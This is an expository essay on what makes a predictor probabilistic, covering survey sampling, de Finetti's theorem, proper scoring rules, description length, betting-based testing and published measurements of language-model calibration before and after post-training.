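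A small example shows where the probability comes from. Five patients waited 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50 minutes, so the average is 20. A clerk draws two of them by lot and averages their waits. The ten possible pairs give averages of

7.5, 10, 12.5, 12.5, 15, 17.5, 27.5, 30, 32.5 and 35 minutes.

These ten numbers average exactly 20, and seven of them are within 10 minutes of it, so the clerk's estimate has a 70% probability of being within 10 minutes of the true average. The five waits are fixed numbers, and no distribution produced them. If the clerk had taken the first two patients of the day instead, no such probability would apply to the estimate.

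The lots can give people different chances of selection. In 1952, Horvitz and Thompson published an estimate that weights each case by one divided by its probability of selection. If the clerk draws one in ten patients from busy mornings and one in fifty from quiet mornings, each patient drawn from a busy morning counts as ten and each from a quiet morning as fifty.

Neyman wrote that his intervals are valid "whatever the unknown properties of the population". This is too strong for averages, because the intervals rely on the sample average being approximately normal. As in Bahadur and Savage's argument, a sample can easily miss one enormous wait that greatly raises the average. But the clerk can calculate a valid interval for the share of patients who waited more than half an hour, for any list.

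According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history published by Statistics Canada, statisticians accepted Neyman's approach almost universally, and it became standard in official statistics. But an investigator controls only who is selected. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) notes that gaps in the list, people who don't respond and measurement errors can still affect such surveys. If the clerk telephones 400 randomly chosen patients, and those who waited longest are the most eager to talk, the survey will overestimate the waits. One remedy, from 1946, is to randomly choose some of the people who didn't reply and interview them in person.

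Nobody can draw lots among next year's patients, because they can't be listed yet. *Beyond p values* (2016) considers whether a country's present inhabitants can count as a random sample from a population that includes future ones, and notes that conventional inference assumes they can. The same question arises for Höltgen and Williamson's urn, which contains future cases, because drawing lots supports the counting argument only for cases that already exist.

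### Distributions as idealizations

A distribution can be useful even if nothing in the world corresponds to it exactly. Hardt and Recht call a distribution "a sketch of a population". In their snail example, two skewed curves and the proportion of males can be described with seven numbers, and they lead to the same guesses as counting every snail. The curves don't match the population exactly, but they are much easier to use than a complete count.

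Many researchers assume distributions in this way. *Debiased machine learning for combining probability and non-probability survey data* (2025) treats the surveyed population as fixed, and uses a hypothetical process that generated it only for studying what happens as the population grows. *Random Variables aren't Random* (2025) describes distributions as mathematical objects that can model real populations, and attributes randomness only to physical processes such as drawing lots.

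Höltgen and Williamson accept that the idealization works for stable devices such as dice. If someone rolls a fair eight-sided die and a fair twenty-sided die, they can give each pair of faces a probability of 1/160 and expect good results over many throws. Höltgen explains that people can't do better in practice because the throws are so chaotic. But the probabilities still depend on what the forecaster knows. In the 1960s, the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the standard odds, and used it in casinos.

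The disagreement is therefore partly about which domains are stable enough for a distribution to be a good idealization. Höltgen and Williamson suggest that many languages may be stable enough, so they don't extend all of their criticism to language models. For the clinic, the idealization may be good for a few weeks but not across a change of staff.

### Reasoning as if a distribution existed

De Finetti rejected objective probabilities. In a 1974 preface quoted in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, he wrote that probabilistic reasoning "merely stems from our being uncertain about something". But his theorem in *La prévision* (1937) gives people who share this view a reason to calculate as if an unknown distribution existed.

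Suppose the weather office regards every ordering of wet and dry days as equally probable, for any number of days. The theorem then states that the office's probability for a particular sequence of n days with k wet ones must have the form

∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) dM(p),

where M is a probability measure over the numbers p from 0 to 1. This is exactly the calculation of a Bayesian who believes that each day independently has the same unknown chance p of rain, and whose prior for p is M.

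Suppose K of the N days in some period are wet. Since all orderings are equally probable, the first n days are like n balls drawn from an urn without replacement. If we put each ball back after drawing it, the draws are i.i.d. with a chance of rain of K/N. The two ways of drawing differ only if the same ball comes up twice, which has probability at most n(n − 1)/(2N). For 30 days out of 10,000, this is 4.35%, so treating the days as i.i.d. with an unknown chance of rain changes the probability of any event by at most 4.35 percentage points. The difference disappears as N grows.

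The unknown chance p is therefore the long-run share of wet days, and M expresses the office's uncertainty about that share. For example, a uniform M is equivalent to treating every number of wet days from 0 to n as equally probable, for every n. Both statements lead to the same forecasts, but the second refers only to days that somebody could observe. A more general version of the theorem covers the clinic's waits by replacing p with an unknown distribution of waits.

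The theorem is about what the office believes, so it can't show that the belief is a good one. Rougier (2015), in *Exchangeability, the 'Histogram Theorem', and population inference*, explains that someone who treats a population as exchangeable chooses to ignore everything about it except the values collected in the sample. An office that does this ignores the dates of its records, so its forecasts will be too low if the climate is getting wetter. If the office believes that wet days come in runs, the theorem doesn't apply to it.

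## Can a predictor be probabilistic if no distribution is assumed for the data?

A predictor can be probabilistic regardless of what anyone assumes about the data, if "probabilistic" means only that it outputs a probability measure over the possible outcomes. For example, a follower of de Finetti can forecast a 70% chance of rain without believing that any distribution produced the weather. The forecast is a probability measure because it assigns 0.7 to rain and 0.3 to dry weather. However, people often use "probabilistic" to mean something stronger.

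### Three claims about a forecast

An office that announces a 70% chance of rain might be making any of these claims:

- The output is a probability measure.
- The output agrees with frequencies, so about 70% of the days with this forecast are wet.
- A distribution produced the weather, either the one the office announced or some other.

You can check from the forecasts alone that a predictor outputs a probability measure. A desert weather office that announces a 70% chance of rain every evening passes this check, even if it never rains and the forecasts don't match the frequencies. Passing also doesn't depend on how the weather is generated. The office could announce 70% every evening even if someone had written out each day's weather in advance.

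A forecast's agreement with observed frequencies doesn't show that a distribution produced the data. If wet and dry days alternate by a fixed rule, a daily forecast of a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, although the weather isn't random. Even if every day did have a 70% chance of rain, exactly seven out of ten days would be wet only 27% of the time. Frequencies are reliably close to the true probabilities only over long records.

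In *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Vovk (2018) sorts predictions in a similar way. Some are decisions, which can be good or bad but not true or false, and a loss function measures their quality. Others are statements about reality, which people can test and reject. Between these are predictions that succeed if they match the frequencies of observed events. Learning theory has mostly studied decisions, while the foundations of probability are about statements, so two people can give the same 70% probability and have their predictions judged by different standards.

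### Does a loss function bring in a distribution?

One might suspect that a method that minimizes a loss has assumed a distribution without admitting it. The suspicion has some basis. For a normal distribution with mean m and a fixed standard deviation σ,

−log f(y) = (y − m)² / (2σ²) + log(σ√(2π)).

The last term doesn't depend on m, so the m with the lowest total squared error also has the highest normal likelihood. Absolute error corresponds in the same way to a density with a sharp peak and longer tails than the normal. A model's total log loss is already minus its log-likelihood.

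But two methods can give the same answer without making the same assumption. Suppose three patients waited 10, 20 and 90 minutes. The number with the lowest total squared error is their average, 40, and the number with the lowest total absolute error is their median, 20. These are facts about three numbers, and they would still hold if someone had made the numbers up. If a distribution did produce the waits, then

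E[(Y − m)²] = variance + (mean − m)²,

so minimizing squared error leads to the mean for any distribution with a finite variance.

The normal assumption matters when the clinic draws further conclusions. The normal distribution with the highest likelihood for these three waits gives a 13% probability to a negative wait. A clinic that only minimized squared error has made no such claim. It also can't claim that its average is the most efficient estimate, which would require a family of distributions. (With log loss, someone can likewise look for the closest member of a family while believing that the family is misspecified.)

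A loss function reflects a judgment about which errors matter. Squared error, for example, gives a few long waits a large influence on the prediction. The clinic should choose its loss according to what patients and staff need, and this choice is not an assumption about how waits arise.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Some losses give forecasters an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 60%, and the loss is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry). Announcing 60% has an expected loss of 0.48, but announcing 100% has an expected loss of only 0.40. Squared error removes this incentive. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) calculates that the honest forecast then has an expected loss of 0.24. Announcing 65% would raise it to 0.2425.

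A scoring rule is a penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome. A rule for scoring rain forecasts, for example, is proper if, whenever the probability of rain is q, a forecast of q has the lowest possible expected penalty. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the squared-error rule, now called the Brier score, to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier. They credit the general concept to John McCarthy's work in 1956.

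The proof for the Brier score takes one line. If the forecast is p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. For log loss, the expected penalty exceeds its minimum by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q, which is also zero only when p equals q.

The expectation is taken over a distribution q, which can represent different things. In *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, Dawid and Musio (2014) define q as the forecaster's own belief, so under a proper score, forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel also consider the case where q is the distribution that generates the data. In that case, a method that minimizes the average score on i.i.d. data can be expected to approach q if its model contains q.

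We can also let q be a frequency, the share of wet days among all the days on which the office forecast p. The average Brier score on those days is exactly q(1 − q) + (p − q)², by the same algebra. If the office said 50% on ten days and seven were wet, the average is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25. This reading involves no belief and no data-generating distribution, and the office could have improved its score on those days only by forecasting closer to 70%.

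The same forecast is best under every proper score, but different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose it rains on 5% of days, and one forecaster always gives a 0.1% chance of rain while another always gives 11%. The first does better on the Brier score, averaging 0.0024 above the minimum compared with 0.0036 for the second. The second does much better on log loss, which heavily penalizes forecasts that an event is nearly impossible when it then happens.

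Dawid and Musio show that every decision problem has its own proper score. In the umbrella example, getting wet is a loss of 4 and carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1. We can score a forecast by the loss of someone who acts on it. This score is proper but not strictly proper, since forecasts of 30% and 60% both lead people to carry umbrellas and so get the same score.

### Laplace's rule for ten days of weather

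In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for forecasting the next outcome from past ones. After k wet days out of n, it gives a probability of rain of

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the usual derivation, which assumes, as Bayes did, that the chance of rain is constant but unknown and that all its possible values are equally probable. But an office can use the formula without believing either assumption.

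Suppose it does so for ten days, of which seven are wet. Its forecasts give the actual sequence a probability, which is the product of the probabilities they gave to each day's weather. The denominators are 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 11. The numerators are 1 to 7 for the wet days and 1 to 3 for the dry ones. Whatever order the days come in, the product is

(7! × 3!) / 11! = 1/1,320.

Taking minus the logarithm to base 2 gives a total log loss of 10.4 bits. In hindsight, the best fixed forecast would have been 70% every day. It gives the sequence a probability of 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, about 1/450, for a log loss of 8.8 bits. Laplace's rule therefore lost 1.6 bits more because the share of wet days wasn't known in advance.

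This gap has a limit that holds for every sequence, and the number 1,320 shows why. It equals 11 × 120, where 11 is the number of possible counts of wet days, from 0 to 10, and 120 is the number of ways to arrange seven wet days among ten. In general, if C is the number of arrangements with the observed count, Laplace's rule gives each arrangement a probability of 1/[(n + 1)C]. A fixed forecast also gives all C arrangements the same probability. These can't add up to more than 1, so each is at most 1/C. The best fixed forecast can therefore be at most n + 1 times as probable as Laplace's, and the gap is never more than

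log₂(n + 1) bits.

For ten days the limit is 3.5 bits, which Laplace's rule reaches if every day is wet. For 1,000 days it is 10 bits, or a hundredth of a bit per day. The proof only counts arrangements, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the assumptions used to derive the formula.

The guarantee is relative to fixed forecasts and applies to log loss. *A Universal Probability Assignment for Prediction of Individual Sequences* (2013) points out that Laplace's forecasts are inadequate when the loss is the number of wrong yes-or-no predictions. An office that predicts whichever outcome is more probable is copying the constant expert with the best record, so alternating weather can again make it wrong every day. The probabilities stay close to 50%, so their log loss stays close to that of the best fixed forecast. The paper's solution is to add a little random noise to the observed frequencies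 before using them.

### Probabilities as code lengths

Suppose a clerk wants to send the ten days' weather to a colleague as a string of zeros and ones. The clerk can first send the number of wet days, which has 11 possible values, and then say which of the 120 arrangements occurred. This takes log₂ 11 + log₂ 120 = 10.4 bits, the same as the log loss of Laplace's rule.

The match is an instance of a general correspondence due to Claude Shannon. A message is easy to decode if no codeword is the beginning of another. Under this requirement, the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords is at most 1, which limits how many codewords can be short. Code lengths therefore define something very like a probability measure. Conversely, every probability measure P has a code that uses −log₂ P(x) bits for the sequence x, apart from rounding. The correspondence also works one day at a time, because a forecaster's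 daily log losses add up to the code length of the whole sequence, as *Universal coding, intrinsic volumes, and metric complexity* (2023) notes.

Jorma Rissanen, an information theorist, made this the basis of an approach to statistics called minimum description length. It chooses the model that minimizes the combined length of the model's description and the data's description using that model. A code based on a 70% chance of rain needs only 8.8 bits for the ten days, but the receiver has to know the 70% figure. If the clerk picks it from 11 possible shares, sending it as well brings the total to 12.3 bits. Sending the weather directly, with one bit per day, takes 10 bits, so ten days are too few for any of these descriptions to save space. With 700 wet days out of 1,000, Laplace's code does save space, needing 886 bits instead of 1,000.

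On this view, a 70% forecast of rain is a plan to encode the outcome in about half a bit if it rains and 1.7 bits if it doesn't. The plan can be good or bad for a particular record, but it isn't a claim about what produced the rain. Even the weights on different models are code lengths. *Computational Mechanics*, a survey of pattern discovery, notes that Rissanen doesn't interpret them as a Bayesian prior.

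Asking which code is best on average reintroduces a data-generating distribution. Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* states that if the data are distributed according to P, the code based on P has the lowest expected length. Rissanen's approach can use this fact without assuming that such a P exists.

### Four accounts of a 70% forecast

A realist thinks that a 70% forecast estimates a probability that exists in the world. On this view, proper scores are useful because in the long run they favor the forecaster whose probabilities are closest to the true ones. The realist can agree that the office in the desert outputs a probability measure, but will say the measure is false. Realism most easily explains why a good forecaster should do well on new cases, but it has to answer the arguments that no single distribution generates data about people.

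For a Bayesian, the forecast expresses a degree of belief. De Finetti gave a reason why such numbers should form a probability measure, and it doesn't depend on how the weather arises. Suppose a forecaster gives rain 60% and dry weather 50%, which add up to 110%. Compare the total squared errors with those of someone who says 55% and 45%:

| Forecasts for rain and dry weather | If it rains | If it is dry |
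|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 0.410 | 0.610 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The second forecaster does better whatever happens. De Finetti proved that any set of forecasts that breaks the rules of probability can be beaten this way, and later work extended the result to many other proper scores. This is a good argument for outputting a probability measure, but the office in the desert already does that, and coherent beliefs don't have to fit the facts.

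It is also unclear whose belief a computer program's output expresses. A participant in the online dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* suggests treating the probabilities as "numbers in your estimator-algorithm" and then studying how well the algorithm performs. This interpretation is enough for computing scores and proving regret bounds.

In 1984, Philip Dawid proposed the prequential principle, a name that combines "predictive" and "sequential". It states that an assessment of a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed. What the forecaster would have said in other weather is irrelevant, and so is the method. For example, we can calculate

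Z = Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ) / √[Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)],

where pᵢ is the forecast for day i and yᵢ is 1 if it rained. If the forecasts were the true chances of rain given everything that happened before, Z would lie between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time in long records. If the office says 70% on 100 days and 60 are wet, Z is −2.2, which is evidence against its forecasts. The days don't need to be independent, and nobody has to write down a distribution for all possible weather.

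The principle suits predictors whose makers assume no distribution, because only the forecasts and outcomes are available to examine. But under this principle a physicist and a lucky guesser receive the same evaluation if their forecasts have been the same. Someone deciding whose future forecasts to trust may reasonably consider how each made the earlier ones.

Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk go further and base probability on betting. In their game-theoretic probability, which builds on ideas of Richard von Mises and Jean Ville, a forecast is an offer to bet at the corresponding odds. A skeptic starts with one dollar, may never go into debt, and tries to get rich by betting against the forecasts. If the forecasts were the true chances, the skeptic would have at most a 1/K probability of ever turning that dollar into K dollars, so a skeptic who turns it into a hundred discredits the forecaster.

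Suppose the office always says 50%, and the skeptic bets as if the chance of rain were 70%. Each wet day multiplies the skeptic's money by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. One dollar becomes $2.28 after ten days, seven of them wet, and $61 after 50 days, 35 of them wet. A skeptic who doesn't know the 70% in advance can bet according to Laplace's rule instead, and has 78 cents after the ten days but $9.81 after the 50.

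These are the log losses in another form. The 50% forecasts lose 10 bits over the ten days and the 70% forecasts lose 8.8, and two to the power of the difference is 2.28. The four accounts differ on what a probability is, but this calculation can be used to compare forecasters under any of them. The betting account seems to best suit a predictor that assumes no distribution, because it lets people test the forecasts as statements without first assuming that the weather is random.

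### Calibration without foresight

Defensive forecasting can make forecasts approximately calibrated by correcting past errors, whatever the weather does. One could object that calibration is therefore no achievement, and that a system that gets it this way only imitates a probabilistic forecaster.

Perdomo and Recht accept much of this. They consider someone who predicts a basketball player's next free throw from the player's past success rate. This person can calculate the rate correctly from any record, but the prediction assumes that the rate will continue, and nothing in the record can show that it will. Perdomo and Recht describe the probabilities in defensive forecasting as bookkeeping.

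Harder tests don't entirely solve the problem. In 1976, Leonid Levin studied tests that assign a number to each pair of forecast and outcome. If the outcome is drawn from the forecast, the number's expected value is at most 1, so a very large number is a reason to reject the forecast. Levin proved that, under mild technical conditions, every such test has a forecast that scores at most 1 whatever the outcome. Vovk notes that no program can compute this forecast for the most demanding test, which combines all others of a certain kind. But defensive forecasting shows that a program can compute it for many practical tests.

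A forecaster can match the observed frequencies without foresight, as the objection says, but its forecasts are still probabilities, because a probability measure doesn't require foresight. Calibrated forecasters can also differ in quality, and betting can separate them. Suppose one office forecasts 50% every day, another forecasts 90% on half of the days and 10% on the rest, and both are perfectly calibrated. A skeptic who used the second office's forecasts to bet against the first would multiply their money by about 40 every ten days.

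The first office could protect itself by adding the second office's forecasts to the information it uses for its corrections. But its bookkeeping works only for the tests it was designed to pass, while an office that knows about the weather also does well on tests that others think of later. Even a low score describes only past days, and relying on it for tomorrow requires the same assumption as relying on the free-throw rate.

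### What language models output

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It calculates a score for each token, takes exponentials to make the scores positive, and divides them by their sum. The output is a probability measure by construction. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives a probability for a whole text, just as the office's daily forecasts give one for ten days of weather.

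In the main stage of training, called pretraining, a program adjusts the model to reduce its log loss on a large collection of text. We can describe this as maximum likelihood or as looking for a short code, and neither description requires assuming that a distribution produced the text. When the model writes, a program usually picks each token at random with the probabilities the model gives, sometimes after modifying them. If the program uses them unmodified, the model's text, unlike human text, is known to come from the distribution the model outputs.

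One way to compare a model's distribution with human text is to check whether its log loss on the text matches the loss its output implies. If the office always forecasts a 70% chance of rain and rain occurs with that probability, its average log loss will be about 0.88 bits. If half of the days are wet, it will be 1.13 bits. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) makes this comparison for models from four families, with 5,000 examples in each setting and texts of up to 1,024 tokens. The actual and implied losses differ, and the gap shrinks slowly as models grow. In a model with ten times as many parameters, the gap is smaller by roughly half for programming problems but only by about a fifth for stories. This is evidence that human text doesn't come from the models' distributions, but it doesn't show whether the text comes from some other distribution.

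### Why log loss favors calibration

Pretraining has no explicit calibration objective, but miscalibration increases log loss. Suppose a model gives 70% to its most probable answer on many questions, and this answer is right for only 60% of them. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the average log loss by 0.03 bits per question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about all the responses to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. If the total probability the model gives these responses differs from their share of the training distribution, scaling it up or down would reduce the loss. A training program that can make such simple changes should therefore end with only a small difference between the two.

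This is only a weak form of calibration. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text the same probability passes their check without any information about the language. Similarly, a model with no information about someone's birthday is perfectly calibrated if it gives each of 365 dates the same probability. But if a program then picks one of those dates at random and states it as a fact, it will be wrong 99.7% of the time. A calibrated model can therefore produce many false statements, because the reader sees only one answer and not its probability.

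They also blame the way people grade models. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Absolute loss has the same fault, because it rewards a forecaster who believes 60% for reporting 100%. They propose, for example, deducting nine points for each error, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

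Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the theory from tokens to meanings. They group texts by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, and define the model's confidence as the total probability of the most probable group. They prove that this confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment based on it alone, such as lowering every 70% to 60%, would reduce the log loss.

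They then conjecture that pretraining will remove such errors when the adjustment is easy to learn. A model can make the adjustment only if it can predict, before writing its first word, how its answers will be distributed. This should be possible for a question about a capital city but not for a hard calculation that the model works out step by step. The argument also gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a reward rather than to reduce its log loss.

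### How well calibrated are they?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early result that fits this account. It described the pretrained GPT-4 as "highly calibrated" on part of MMLU, a test with four-option questions in 57 subjects. Post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give the answers people want, reduced its calibration.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory much more broadly, in over 650 evaluations of open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, using two collections of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question, they sampled 50 answers from the model, grouped them by meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and small models were calibrated about as well as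 large ones.

Post-trained models were often overconfident, but pretrained models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. On the easier problems, their most common answer was almost always right, yet it made up much less than 100% of the 50 answers. Better reasoning had improved their accuracy, but their confidence had not risen to match.

One comparison used three versions of the same Mistral model. The first had only been pretrained, the second had also been trained on example answers with log loss, and the third had then been trained on people's preferences as well. Only the third was badly miscalibrated. The comparison covers a single family of models, but it supports the view that the change of objective matters more than further training itself.

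In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the effect on MMLU for six open models. They took each model's confidence from the probabilities of the letters A to D and sorted the confidences into ten ranges. The calibration error is the average difference between confidence and the share of correct answers in each range, weighted by the number of cases in that range.

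| Model | Accuracy: pretrained | Accuracy: post-trained, chat format | Calibration error: pretrained | Calibration error: post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 69% | 7 points | 17 points |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% | 79% | 6 points | 11 points |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% | 73% | 4 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% | 83% | 4 points | 14 points |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% | 58% | 6 points | 42 points |
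| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% | 74% | 10 points | 25 points |

The average error rose by 15.8 points, from 6.2 to 22.0, even though every model became more accurate. Post-training accounted for 13.1 points. The chat format, which presents the question as a user's message and the answer as the model's reply, added the other 2.7.

People who use a chatbot usually see its words, not its token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed the models each of the four options in turn and asked for a confidence between 0% and 100%. The average calibration error was 39 points for the pretrained models and 61 points for the post-trained ones in chat format. The stated confidence was 18 points higher on average when the same answer appeared as the model's own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. Presenting the answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to get a somewhat better figure.

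A model can thus have well-calibrated token probabilities but make badly calibrated statements about its confidence. Anyone who calls a model calibrated therefore has to specify which outputs they mean and on which questions, since a model that is well calibrated on MMLU may be badly calibrated when it gives legal advice.

The choice of measure matters too, because a model can bring its calibration error close to zero by always reporting its overall accuracy, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. A model that is right on 70% of questions and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. They contrast calibration error with the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule. This model's Brier score would be 0.21, not zero.

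They also reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. The detailed measurements of 2025 and 2026 come from open models that are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The public therefore knows little about how well the strongest models' probabilities agree with frequencies, although most existing tests already provide the data needed to measure this, namely a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether it is correct.
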